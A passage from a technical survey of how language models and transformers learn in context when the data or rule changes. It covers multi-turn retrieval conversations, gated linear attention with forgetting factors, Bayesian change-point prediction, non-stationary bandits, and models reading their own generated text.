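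Part of this gap may have a simpler cause. In the paper's set-up, the model sees the conversation and the latest search results, but not the passages from earlier searches. If a passage turned up at turn 2 but not at turn 4, the model could use it at turn 4 only if an earlier reply had mentioned it. Deleting the earlier replies would therefore remove useful evidence along with the errors.

One model, Gemma-4-31B, had almost the same average score, falling from 44.3 to 43.6, but its results became much less predictable. The gap between good and bad runs of the same question nearly doubled, from 7.6 points to 15.0, because its best runs improved and its worst runs got worse. The scoring may contribute to this, since it counts the best of the several answers a model can give in a conversation.

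Without retrieval, the ten models' good and bad runs declined by similar amounts, so unreliability stayed at about 16 points. Laban and colleagues' conclusion that conversation mainly makes models less reliable doesn't seem to hold for every kind of task.

Handa and Azad also had the user restate everything in a final message and searched with that message alone. This recovered 92% to 123% of the loss for HippoRAG, ToG-2 and LightRAG, but at most 39% for the other methods. The model's earlier replies were still in the prompt, so in this setting they can't have done much lasting harm. The recovery looks larger than it might otherwise because the restated question repairs a poor search and the extra turn gives the model another chance to answer.

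### Where the explanations agree and conflict

A single error can have several of these causes. The misread request, the early answer and the reply that stayed in the prompt could each partly explain why Llama-3.1-8B invented pastries that the user hadn't named. Poor retrieval can add to the loss without contradicting any of these explanations.

The accounts differ on which change should help. If early answers do harm because they stay in the prompt, preventing them should help at least as much as deleting them afterwards. Deleting them recovered some accuracy on maths problems, but making them rarer helped some models and made Qwen worse. These results may not conflict, because they come from different models and tasks. Applying both changes to the same conversations would be a direct test.

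Restating the user's facts in one message has helped most consistently. It helped in the original experiments and in all four models that Kamiński and colleagues tested, and it removed the whole loss with some retrieval methods. These results don't favour one explanation over the others, because a restatement clarifies the request, improves the search and gives the model a fresh attempt after all the information has arrived. It may also help just because the facts are no longer scattered.

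Most of this research has little to do with a change in the source of the data. Earlier replies do change what the prompt contains, because the model's own text enters it as if it were evidence. Theorists also study this kind of feedback in isolation. Misreading a request resembles starting with a bad prior about the user, which later messages should correct. Timing an answer requires a decision about when to act, which even a model that predicted the user's next message perfectly could get wrong. Rewording comes closest to covariate shift, because the question is the same but its form is less familiar. The idea of unfamiliar input hardly applies to BM25, which only matches words and has no training data for an input to depart from.

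The tasks with revised prices are an exception, because the correct value changes within the prompt. But the user announces each change, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a pattern. The outdated price should lose all its weight as soon as the user replaces it, while the cat should count as much at turn 45 as it did at turn 2. A single forgetting factor (λ) can't do both, because it weights information only by its age.

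## April 2026: predicting a rule that drifts slowly

A single forgetting factor suits a rule that drifts at a steady rate, because an example's age then determines how useful it is. Qin and colleagues published an exact analysis of this case at the ICLR conference in April 2026. They calculated how well one simplified attention layer can predict a drifting rule and how much forgetting improves its predictions.

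Each prompt contains n pairs with outputs yᵢ = wᵢ · xᵢ, and the rule follows the drift equation introduced earlier:

wᵢ = ρ wᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ.

Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process. The layer has to predict the output for a new input under the next rule in the sequence, wₙ₊₁. With ρ = 0.9 and noise that keeps the variance of w constant, rules 20 steps apart have a correlation of about 0.12, so the older rule accounts for only about 1.5% of the variance of the current one. Examples that old are therefore nearly useless.

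(Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Task Diversity*, also study non-stationary tasks, but theirs change from one training step to the next, while each prompt keeps a single rule.)

### From equal weights to fading weights

Linear attention can read a prompt one token at a time. It keeps a matrix S, called the state, and each token adds the product of its value and its key:

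S ← S + v kᵀ.

The output is S multiplied by the query. In this set-up each token holds one pair, and the last token holds the new input with a 0 in place of the missing output. After training, the key carries the input x and the value carries the output y. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the prediction is

s × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query), summed over the n examples,

where s is a number that the layer learns. An example counts for more if its input resembles the query, but its position makes no difference.

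Gated linear attention multiplies the state by λ before each addition:

S ← λS + v kᵀ.

An example's contribution therefore shrinks by a factor of λ with every later token, and the prediction becomes

s × Σ λⁿ⁺¹⁻ⁱ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query).

With λ = 0.9, the newest example has a weight of 0.9 and one from 20 steps back has a weight of 0.12. Setting λ to 1 gives linear attention again. According to *Test-time regression* (2025), designers added forgetting for a different reason. The state has a fixed size, so it can store only limited information, and linear attention can get worse as a sequence grows.

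### What training reaches

The first theorem shows that, for a given λ and a ρ below 1, an idealised form of gradient training reaches the layer's best possible weights. The proof requires training to start from small weights of a particular kind, but the experiments started from random weights and still behaved as predicted. With a constant rule and no forgetting, the theorem reduces to the earlier one in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*.

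The theorem treats λ as fixed. Qin and colleagues call the result a "learnable recency bias", but in their analysis they train only the other weights and then compare the errors for different values of λ. This doesn't prove that training would find the best value.

The second theorem gives the error after training. For d-dimensional inputs with a variance of 1 in every direction, the expected squared error is

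d × (D₄ − D₁² / ((d + 2) D₂ + D₃)).

Here D₄ is the variance of each entry of the current rule, so d × D₄ is the error of always predicting 0. D₁ measures how strongly the weighted examples correlate with the current rule. D₂ reflects the randomness of the individual inputs, and D₃ reflects the overlap between examples that carry similar information. The d + 2 comes from assuming that the inputs are Gaussian.

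If the variance of w is constant and the prompt is very long, the formula simplifies. As a share of the error of always predicting 0, the error is

1 − ρ²(1 − λ²) / ((1 − λρ)(d + 2 − dλρ)).

For ρ = 0.9, ten dimensions and λ = 0.84, this gives 78%. The next table shows the results of the full formula for shorter prompts, with the layer trained separately for each length.

| Examples in the prompt | Error with λ = 1 | Error with λ = 0.84 |
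|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81% | 79% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 50 | 94% | 78% |
| 100 | 97% | 78% |

Linear attention does best with eight examples and gets worse as more arrive. It can't ignore the old ones, and can limit the error they cause only by making all its predictions smaller. With forgetting, extra examples don't make predictions worse, but they stop helping after about 20.

### The best forgetting factor

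As with the coin flips, the best λ balances random error against outdated evidence. It rises with the persistence of the rule. These are the results for long prompts in ten dimensions:

| ρ | Best λ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 88% |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 78% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 38% |

The best λ is always a little below ρ here. As the number of dimensions grows, it approaches ρ. Qin and colleagues derive this limit for two cases, very long prompts and rules with very little noise, and warn that λ = ρ isn't the best choice in general. (They describe the loss as an inverse U as λ varies, but by their own formula the loss is an upright U, with its minimum below λ = 1.)

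Prompt length has a smaller effect on the best λ. For ρ = 0.9 in ten dimensions, the best λ falls from 0.88 with two examples to 0.84 in a long prompt. Length has a much larger effect on how much a bad choice of λ worsens the predictions. With two examples, λ = 1 is almost as good as the best value, but with 100 examples it loses nearly everything the layer could have learned.

An earlier paper helps to explain why the best λ is close to ρ. Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Gating is Weighting*, allow every example its own rule and its own weight. For inputs with a variance of 1, they prove that the best weights are

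(R + (d + σ² + 1) I)⁻¹ r,

where r lists the correlation of each example's rule with the query's rule, R contains the correlations between the examples' rules, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs. In many dimensions the middle term dominates, and the weights become proportional to r. Each example then counts in proportion to its relevance, which under steady drift means powers of ρ. In fewer dimensions R matters more. Recent examples already contain part of what the older ones could add, so the older ones deserve less weight and the best λ drops below ρ.

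The formula in this earlier analysis includes drift with a constant variance as a special case, because it allows the rules to differ from one example to the next. Qin and colleagues nevertheless describe the analysis as limited to stationary regression. Their paper adds a proof of what training converges to under drift, and it also covers rules whose variance changes and tests that differ from training.

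The formula also shows that, under steady drift and with a very long prompt, the layer loses nothing by having one λ instead of a separate weight for each example, because the best weights are exact powers of a single number. If the rule instead stays still for 50 examples and then moves quickly, no fixed λ suits both periods, and abrupt changes are even harder to handle.

Real gated models can adjust how much they forget. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the forget gate in standard gated linear attention as input-dependent, which means that how much of the past is kept depends partly on each token. But a token can trigger forgetting only if something in it signals a change. When Li and colleagues trained a gated layer on prompts made of several tasks, it did worse without marker tokens between the tasks. A gate between 0 and 1 also can't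 favour an older example over a newer one within a layer, because everything that shrinks the newer one shrinks the older one too.

### Drift that differs from training

The third theorem gives the error on test prompts whose length, amount of drift, noise or input distribution differs from training. The layer is sensitive to such changes because its trained weights, including the learned number s, stay the same.

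Suppose a layer with λ = 0.84 has trained on drift with ρ = 0.9, again in ten dimensions. If the test rule is constant, the layer's error is 53% of the error of always predicting 0. A linear attention layer trained on constant rules would have an error of only 10% with 100 examples. The opposite mismatch is worse. On prompts of 100 examples with ρ = 0.9, the layer trained on constant rules has an error of 107%, so always predicting 0 would be more accurate. Its learned s is right for 100 examples that follow the same rule, but makes the predictions too large when the rule drifts.

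Changing λ at test time can help, and the theorem allows it. Qin and colleagues trained a layer with λ = 0.9 and tested it with other values on prompts of 10, 50 and 100 examples. The choice of λ had a large effect on the error at every length. But choosing a new λ requires some knowledge of how quickly the rule is drifting.

### Against classical filters

Engineers have long tracked drifting quantities with adaptive filters, which update an estimate after every observation. Qin and colleagues compared the gated layer with two such filters. Least mean squares (LMS) moves its estimate a small step in the direction that would have reduced the latest error. Recursive least squares (RLS) refits all the past data, using a forgetting factor to give older data less weight.

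The inputs had ten dimensions. Each entry of the rule started with a variance of 1, and noise added 0.01 to the variance at each step. The variance changes over time. With ρ = 0.9 it falls to about 0.05, so the absolute errors depend on ρ partly because the size of the rule does. The LMS and RLS errors in the table come from the paper. The paper shows the gated layer's errors only as curves, so the table's values for that layer come from the paper's theorem, with the best λ for each ρ. The last column is the expected error of always predicting 0 once the starting rule has faded.

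| ρ | LMS | RLS | One gated layer | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.925 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| 0.975 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.1 | 2.03 |

The gated layer has the lowest error in every row, as the paper reports, but the comparison favours it because it uses the best λ for each ρ, while the filters kept the same settings throughout. RLS had a forgetting factor of 0.98, which gives a total weight of 50 examples, and the LMS step of 0.01 corresponds to a memory of roughly 100 examples. Both filters adapt far too slowly for a rule that loses most of its correlation within ten steps. At ρ = 0.8 they were hardly better than predicting 0.

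A more demanding comparison is the Kalman filter, which makes the best possible prediction for this kind of drift if it knows ρ and the amount of noise. For ρ = 0.9 in ten dimensions, each example removes at least a tenth of the remaining uncertainty on average. Drift then multiplies what is left by 0.81 and adds 0.19. The uncertainty therefore settles at or below the solution of u = 0.81 × 0.9 × u + 0.19, which is about 70% of the error of always predicting 0, compared with 78% for the best single gated layer.

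Adding layers reduced both training and test error in the experiments. Qin and colleagues suggest that different layers track different timescales of drift. That may be true of richer data, but the rule in this experiment has only one timescale, set by ρ. Li and colleagues prove that one gated layer can perform one step of gradient descent on the weighted examples, and that several layers can perform several steps. This suggests another explanation for the lower error. Extra steps let a network correct its first estimate, which would help even if every layer forgot at the same rate.

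### Sentiment and inference

To test the idea on language, Qin and colleagues took GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 117 million parameters, and replaced its softmax attention with linear attention in one version and gated linear attention with λ = 0.9 in another. They trained both versions for 1,000 steps on prompts with 20 examples from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They did the same with ten examples from MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gated version was more accurate and more confident on both datasets.

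The paper's explanation for the gain, that real data is non-stationary, is doubtful because the meaning of "positive" doesn't drift from one SST-2 example to the next. A simpler explanation is that the gate helps each layer give more weight to nearby words. GPT-2 processes tokens rather than whole examples, so with λ = 0.9 a token 20 positions back has 12% of its original weight, and one 100 positions back has about 0.003%. Later layers can pass older information along, but no layer weighs 20 examples in the way the theory describes. A test for drift would have to change the labelling rule gradually along the prompt.

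### Whether ordinary attention can learn to forget

Most language models use softmax attention, which has no built-in λ. Without position information, a single softmax attention layer can't tell recent examples from old ones. This doesn't matter when the rule is constant, so *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) leaves position information out, but that information becomes useful in training when the rule drifts.

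Some position methods, such as ALiBi, make this easy. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score, equal to a slope m times the distance to the token. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the penalty multiplies the token's weight by e⁻ᵐ for every step of distance. Lin, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forgetting Transformer* that this is the same as a fixed forgetting factor, λ = e⁻ᵐ. A slope of 0.105 gives λ = 0.9. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own slope, so a single layer can forget at several rates.

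Lin and colleagues also built a softmax transformer in which each token sets the forgetting factor, and trained it on about 48 billion tokens of text. Some heads learned to concentrate on nearby tokens, while others forgot so slowly that they used the whole context. The model could still find a sentence placed anywhere within the context length used in training. Modeling ordinary text therefore seems to benefit from a mixture of forgetting rates, which the single λ in the theory can't represent.

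*In-Context Learning for Non-Stationary MIMO Equalization* (Jiang, Qin and Zhu, 2025), from the same research group as the theory, is the most direct test of softmax attention under drift. The researchers trained small two-layer transformers to recover radio signals. The link between two transmitting and two receiving antennas drifted according to the same kind of equation, with ρ between 0.9 and 1, and each prompt contained 20 examples. They compared softmax attention with a variant based on LMS, which corrects what the state predicts for each new key instead of fading everything equally. Both worked, and the LMS variant did at least as well as softmax attention.

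Both also beat a standard linear method that knew the current link exactly, probably because the signals could take only a few values, which a trained network can exploit and a linear method can't. The drift was also milder than the range of ρ suggests, because the added noise was so small that the link mostly weakened without changing its pattern. Even at ρ = 0.9, the first and last links in a prompt would have a correlation of about 0.77, compared with 0.12 if the noise had kept the variance constant. The experiment therefore shows that softmax attention can handle slight drift, but not whether the network did so by favouring recent examples.

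Two papers study a related problem, in which a fixed system has a hidden state that changes at every step. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) uses softmax attention to construct a filter that relies only on a window of recent steps, which is an abrupt form of forgetting. With a one-step window, this filter coincides with the Kalman filter. In *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?* (2023), a trained transformer matched a Kalman filter after about 20 steps, even though the Kalman filter was given the system and the transformer had to infer it.

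Attention weights also provide some evidence. In *Between Linear and Sinusoidal* (2025), the right weights for classifying short sequences of events decayed exponentially with time. A one-layer transformer that received the time of each event learned this pattern from about 1,400 training sequences. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) followed GPT-2 models during training on Wikipedia text. Their induction heads had no bias toward recent tokens at first and developed one over roughly 3,000 training steps. But the bias faded within about three tokens. That range is much too short to cover a series of worked examples, and the bias more likely reflects the local structure of sentences.

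Even if each layer favours recent tokens, the whole network may not. Every token can draw on the tokens before it, so the first token influences the last one both directly and through the tokens in between. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network made only of attention layers, this indirect influence makes the first token dominate as the number of layers grows. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds residual connections, which carry each token's own vector from layer to layer and strengthen the influence of recent tokens. Together, the two effects often favour both ends of a prompt over the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average discrepancy between the predicted and measured influence of each position was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for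 the theory without residual connections.

When a language model gives recent coin flips extra weight, it may have learned from its training text that sources drift, or its architecture may favour recent tokens whatever the data. The values of λ fitted to language models can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing networks of the same design, some trained on constant rules and some on drifting ones, would help separate them.

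## April 2026: predicting after a sudden change

When a rule changes suddenly, an example's age matters less than whether it came before or after the change. If the rule changes after pair 12, that pair is as outdated as pair 1, but a forgetting factor of 0.9 would still give it 90% of the weight of pair 13. Dudley and colleagues study how a transformer can instead infer when the change happened and predict from the pairs that came after it.

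In their model, a prompt has two segments:

yᵢ = w₁ · xᵢ + noise, up to pair k

yᵢ = w₂ · xᵢ + noise, after pair k

The noise is Gaussian, and w₁ and w₂ are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution, centred on zero. Someone who knew k would fit ridge regression to the pairs after k. If k is unknown, the Bayesian average described earlier takes this form:

prediction = Σ αₖ × (ridge prediction from the pairs after k), summed over all candidates k,

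where αₖ is the probability, given the data so far, that the change came after pair k. All candidates start with the same probability.

### A four-pair example

Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the pairs (x, y) are (1, 2), (2, 4), (1, −1) and (2, −2). The slope is 2 for the first two pairs and −1 for the others. The calculation needs only running totals:

| After pair | Sum of x² | Sum of xy | Sum of y² |
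|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 25 |

Subtracting a candidate change point's row from the last row gives the sums for the pairs after the change. For a change after pair 2, these are 5 for x² and −5 for xy. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the slope has a prior variance of 4, ridge regression adds ¼ to the sum of x², so the estimated slope is −5/5.25 = −0.95. For a change after pair 3, it is −4/4.25 = −0.94.

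The weights depend on how well each candidate fits all four outputs. A change after pair 2 gets 97% of the weight. A change after pair 3 gets nearly all the rest, although −1 would then be a very noisy output of the old rule. The weighted average slope is −0.95. Ridge regression on all four pairs would give 0.49, which is wrong for both rules.

### The same calculation in a transformer

Dudley and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer to prove that a transformer can approximate this average when the inputs and outputs are bounded. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward part, a small network that processes every position separately.

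1. The first layer computes the running totals. Each token already contains its own products, such as x² and xy. An attention head that gives all tokens equal weight averages these products over the prompt so far, and the feed-forward part multiplies the average by the number of tokens. For this it needs to know the position.
2. At the pair to be predicted, the second layer uses one head per candidate to fetch the totals at that candidate's position, and one more head to fetch the latest totals. Subtraction then isolates each possible new segment.
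3. The last two layers need no attention. They compute a prediction and a probability for each candidate, and then the weighted average.

If the change can come after any pair from 10 to 20, there are 11 candidates, so the second layer needs 12 heads. If the transformer is given the change point, a single head can attend to only the pairs after it, and the transformer doesn't need to compare candidates or take an average. The network can also be narrower, because it stores one set of totals instead of eleven.

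The proof shows that these numbers are sufficient, but not that they are necessary, so another design might work with fewer heads. The experiments don't test this either, because they use the same architecture whatever information the model has about the change.

The printed proof also wrongly cancels the terms for the pairs before each candidate, so its formula for the weights scores only the pairs after it. The canceled terms differ between candidates, because each candidate puts a different set of pairs before the change. Leaving them out favors late candidates, which have fewer outputs to score. In the four-pair example, the formula would give 90% of the weight to a change after pair 4, which has no new pairs to score, and the average slope would be −0.10. The missing terms are easy to restore from the totals at each candidate's position, which describe exactly the pairs before the change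 and which the second layer has already fetched.

The theorem also omits the hypothesis that no change has happened yet, because every candidate change point lies before the pair to be predicted. As stated, it therefore doesn't apply to the predictions that the trained models make before the change. Adding this hypothesis would require no extra heads, because the latest totals already cover the whole prompt.

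### The cost of not knowing

The regression test described earlier, where the change came at positions 10 to 20 in training and after pair 12 in testing, compared four versions of a GPT-2-style transformer. The first received the exact change point from the start, the second received it only after the change, the third received the range of possible change points, and the fourth received no information about the change point. The third and fourth did about equally well, because the fourth could learn the range from its training prompts.

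Before the change, the fully informed version had an advantage because the others had to allow for an early change. To estimate roughly how large this advantage is, suppose the noise is so low that a model can determine the old rule exactly and detect a change at once. When it predicts pair 12, ten change points are still possible, from 11 to 20, and one of them would mean that pair 12 already follows the new rule. The best guess under an unknown new rule is 0, so the best prediction is 9/10 of what the old rule gives. If the old rule still applies, the squared error of this prediction is 1% of the average squared output.

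At pair 13, the first to follow the new rule, nine change points remain possible, and the best prediction is 8/9 of the old rule's prediction. Its expected error is 1 + (8/9)², or about 1.8 times the error of predicting 0. A model with information about the change predicts 0 and avoids the extra error. Dudley and colleagues report a much larger difference, with errors almost ten times "baseline levels" in the versions for which the change was unexpected. That is hard to explain if both rules are independent and equally large on average, unless the baseline is lower than the error of predicting 0.

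The version informed of the change afterwards made one bad prediction and then matched the version informed from the start. The other two needed several more pairs. Their extra error comes from having to detect the change, and it adds to the unavoidable error of learning a new rule.

Dudley and colleagues repeated the test with a dynamical system that multiplies each state by a matrix A and adds noise to produce the next. The matrix changes partway through the sequence. The model predicts the next state, so each observation is both the answer to one prediction and the input for the next. They trained on sequences of 40 states with changes between positions 15 and 25, and tested with a change at position 17. The uninformed transformer again stayed close to Bayesian averaging, and the informed one matched ridge regression on the correct segment.

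### Old data under a new rule

After a change, discarding the old pairs is right only if they reveal nothing about the new rule. In another regression test, the new rule was nearly the negative of the old one:

w₂ = −w₁ + small random differences.

Suppose the slope estimated from the old pairs is 3, with a standard error of 0.3, and the random differences have a standard deviation of 0.4. Before any new pair arrives, the best estimate of the new slope is −3, with a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. If the first new pair is x = 1, y = −2 and the noise has a variance of 1, the estimate moves only to −2.8. A predictor that discarded the old pairs and started from a broad prior with mean 0 and variance 9 would estimate −1.8.

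The transformer with access to the change point closely matched the ideal method, which reverses the sign of the old estimate and then updates it. A forgetting factor can't do this because it only reduces the weight of old examples, which here should count heavily but with the opposite sign. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the two rules are independent.

### Forecasts around known dates

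Dudley and colleagues also tested whether giving a pretrained model the timing of a change improves its predictions. They used TabPFN, a transformer that takes a table as its prompt and predicts missing values from the other rows. The first dataset covered infectious diseases in Thailand from 1980 to 2021. Each series had 30 time steps around a policy change, and the prompt included series for other policy changes, sometimes for other diseases. In one version, an extra column gave the distance to the policy change.

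The model forecast three steps ahead. Giving it the date of the change lowered the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change, which had to predict past it. The advantage faded as data from after the change became available. All versions, including the one without dates, had information about whether the policy was likely to raise or lower the numbers, so the 25% measures only the value of the timing.

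For the financial test, they predicted the next day's value of the S&P 500 and of the federal funds rate, the US overnight interest rate. Average error on both series was lowest when they also used the distance in business days to the nearest announcement by the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. The paper calls this volatility forecasting, but the target is the value itself.

In both applications, someone tells the model when the change happens. They are evidence that a model can use an announced date, but they don't show that it can detect an unannounced change in real data.

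### Changes outside the training pattern

The experiments suggest that training finds suitable weights, at least when the test resembles the training data, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this. A model can't succeed just by always expecting the change at pair 15, the middle of the range from 10 to 20, because the change comes after pair 12. But the regression test doesn't show what happens after a change at pair 5, or after two changes.

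The coin-flip experiments by Genewein and colleagues provide some evidence on unfamiliar patterns. When coins switched at regular intervals, networks learned the schedule, so they didn't need to detect the switches, and they did as well as a predictor that was told every switch. Other networks were trained on a source that switched halfway through the sequence with probability ½, then halfway through each half with probability ½, and so on. These networks were then tested on segments of random length, where the timing they had learned no longer applied. They predicted slightly better than the exact Bayesian algorithm for the original source, but the networks that had matched this algorithm most closely on familiar sequences seemed to do worst on the new ones.

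Repeated changes also make exact averaging harder. With one change in 30 pairs, there are 29 possible positions. With any number of changes, there are 2²⁹ ways to divide the prompt, or about 537 million. Genewein and colleagues compared their networks with an algorithm that averages over all such divisions in time proportional to the square of the length. The algorithm can group together all divisions whose current segment began at the same point, because the next flip depends only on when that segment began. Dudley and colleagues expect that their transformer would need more layers or more width to handle several changes.

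### Regret when the best action changes

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because an agent learns only about the actions it tries. In the simplest case, called a bandit problem, it repeatedly chooses one of several actions and receives a reward. Its dynamic regret is

Σ (reward of the best action in round t − reward received in round t), summed over all T rounds.

Suppose machine A pays 1 in each of the first 500 rounds and nothing in the next 500, while machine B does the reverse. An agent that always plays A earns 500. Always playing B would earn the same, so the agent has no regret measured against the best single machine. But its dynamic regret is 500, because switching from A to B after round 500 would have earned 1,000.

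Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a transformer can keep dynamic regret, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, down to

min{√(JT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T}.

J is the number of changes plus one, and Δ is the total amount by which the rewards change. With 10,000 rounds and three changes, the first expression is √40,000 = 200, or 0.02 per round. If the rewards drift a little in every round, J equals T and the first expression is useless. But if the drift adds up to only 1, the second expression is about 560. No algorithm can achieve a better rate in general. If there is a large change every 100 rounds, though, the bound stays at about 0.1 per round no matter how long the agent plays, so regret per round may not approach zero.

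In the proof, the transformer imitates an existing algorithm called MASTER, which runs copies of a learning method on time windows of different lengths. Long windows suit stable periods, and short ones react to recent data. If the rewards no longer match its predictions, MASTER discards its records and restarts.

To reach the bound, the transformer needs on the order of T³ log T training sequences and an imitation error of at most 1/T³. Chen and colleagues argue that modern language models readily meet such requirements. But for 200 rounds, T³ log T is about 42 million, and the theorem's feed-forward layers would be about 12 billion units wide, before any constants. Their GPT-2 model did well with far less, so the theorem doesn't explain its success.

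In the more demanding experiment, the agent chose among ten actions for 200 rounds, and all rewards were multiplied by a cosine wave. Each time the wave changed sign, the worst action became the best. The transformer had trained on waves with periods between 50 and 200 rounds. In tests with periods of about 56 and 40 rounds, it matched or beat the specialised algorithms. The 40-round period is outside the training range, so this is modest evidence that the transformer can adapt to an unfamiliar rate of change. In the milder experiment, rewards rose for two stretches of 50 rounds. If the rewards for all actions rose together, the best action stayed the same, and the agent mainly had to avoid overreacting.

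### When an old rule returns

The cosine wave also brings old conditions back, so an agent that restarts after every change has to learn them again each time. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) makes this a central point. Old context can be useful, then misleading, then useful again, so neither its age nor its past success shows whether an agent should trust it now.

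Run and Ding recommend testing agents on a rule A, then a rule B, then A again. An agent that uses only recent data can do well after the first change but adapt slowly when A returns. One that gives all its history equal weight may adapt slowly to B but do well when A returns. Average reward can hide both faults, so they also recommend measuring how long recovery takes and comparing results on the same prompt with and without the outdated data. They argue that models are unlikely to learn this kind of judgment reliably unless some training prompts contain evidence that stops being valid. They consider it an open question whether remembering old rules has a provable advantage over favouring recent data.

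Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a transformer with 2.4 million parameters on prompts that switch among up to 25 systems and return to earlier ones. Each system has a matrix U that rotates or reflects a vector of five numbers, and the next vector is always U times the current one. Each segment of a prompt begins with a label for its system, and the labels are assigned afresh in every prompt. When a system returns, its sequence continues from where it stopped.

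A good predictor has to store each system and recognise it later. To predict the first vector after a system returns, it must use the label. For later vectors, it can also check which stored system would have produced the vector it has just seen, because there is no noise. The transformer learned to do this check before it learned to use the label. Its ability to use the label appeared abruptly, after 15 to 25 million training examples, and appeared later when the prompt contained more systems.

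In one test, Daniels and colleagues gave a returning system the label of another system from the same prompt. The transformer's first prediction was wrong, but its later ones were about as good as with the right label. In a second test, they arranged the systems so that all of them would continue with the same vector. That vector couldn't identify the system, but the label still did. The transformer used the label to start the sequence but couldn't use it to continue, so its next prediction was about as bad as always predicting 0.

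The separation isn't complete. Late in training, a label that hadn't appeared in the prompt made the transformer treat a returning system partly as a new one, even after the first step. But the two abilities relied on different connections when the researchers removed as many as possible while preserving one ability at a time. The first prediction needed 200 of the network's 32,936 connections and the second needed 40, with no overlap. They ran this analysis on only one arrangement of systems, in a model from an earlier training run.

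To look for the same pattern in a language model, the researchers tested versions of OLMo-2 7B saved at different stages of training. Each prompt had two examples of English–Spanish translation, labeled "X" and "Y" instead of with the languages' names. The model's accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped after about 50,000 training steps, while accuracy on the second token was higher and rose more gradually. This gap disappeared when the labels named the languages. The model could therefore begin a translation before it could infer the task from the examples. The timing is consistent with two separate mechanisms, but the researchers didn't look for separate circuits in OLMo, and their prompts for it never switched to another task and back.

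## October 2026: what happens when a model keeps reading its own output

If a model keeps generating text without interruption, its own output eventually makes up almost the whole prompt. The model uses each token it generates as evidence for the next, as in the problem of the two boxes, and no outside data corrects a bad guess. Do the statistics of such text eventually stabilize, and does the opening prompt still affect them by then?

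### A model with a limited window

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) covers any model that reads only its last K tokens. At each step the model appends a token to the text in its window, and once the window is full it drops the oldest one. The next window depends only on the current one, so the process is a Markov chain whose states are all the possible windows. A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the model can get from any full window to any other. Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain has a single stationary distribution, which gives the long-run probability of every window, and that the chain approaches this distribution from any prompt.

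Their theorem also limits how long this takes. After n tokens, the probability of any window is within

(1 − 2ε)^(m − 1)

of its long-run value, where m is n/K rounded down and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K tokens.

For realistic models, ε is extremely small. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048. If it picked every token at random, ε would be about 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸, and the bound would take more than 10⁹⁶²⁷ windows to fall by half. Yet the random tokens would replace the entire prompt within a single window. The bound is correct, but it doesn't show how fast the prompt's influence fades in a real model.

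Temperature (τ) strongly affects how quickly even a tiny model reaches its stationary distribution. Zekri and colleagues trained one on 0s and 1s with a window of three tokens, which leaves only 14 possible states. The chain reached its stationary distribution in 30 steps at τ = 2 and in 300 at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.2 it had not reached it after a million. So a stationary distribution can exist but have no bearing on any text that people would generate in practice.

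### A history that never drops out

Blumer and colleagues study models that can attend to everything they have generated. They became interested partly because models sometimes "lock in" to a state, such as a bad argument that no effort can dislodge. They ask whether this can happen with no human involved.

Their simplest model has one attention layer and no position information. Apart from the latest token, it can't tell the order of its history, so all that matters is how often each token has appeared. If P(v) is the frequency of token v after t tokens, the next token changes it by

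(1 − P(v)) / (t + 1) if it is v, and by −P(v) / (t + 1) if it isn't.

The tenth token can shift a frequency by up to 10 percentage points, but the ten-thousandth can shift it by at most 0.01 of a point. Late in a run, the token frequencies in the history therefore change so slowly that one can treat them as constant for a while.

With a frozen history, the next token depends only on the current one. This is a small Markov chain with its own long-run frequencies, π*(P). The history gradually moves toward those frequencies, but as it moves, the chain and its long-run frequencies change too. Blumer and colleagues prove that the result follows the differential equation

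dP/ds = π*(P) − P,

where s is the logarithm of the number of tokens. The individual tokens stay random, but over a long run their frequencies track this equation with probability 1.

Because the equation uses the logarithm of the text's length, going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 counts for as much as going from one million to two million. Any change the equation predicts therefore happens more and more slowly as the text grows.

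### Two tokens, one equilibrium or two

The paper's smallest example has a vocabulary of two tokens and a model that tends to repeat whichever is more common. Let x be the share of token 1 in the history minus the share of token 2. The model picks token 1 with probability ½(1 + tanh(ax/τ)), where a is the strength of the tendency to repeat and tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The equation becomes

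dx/ds = tanh(ax/τ) − x.

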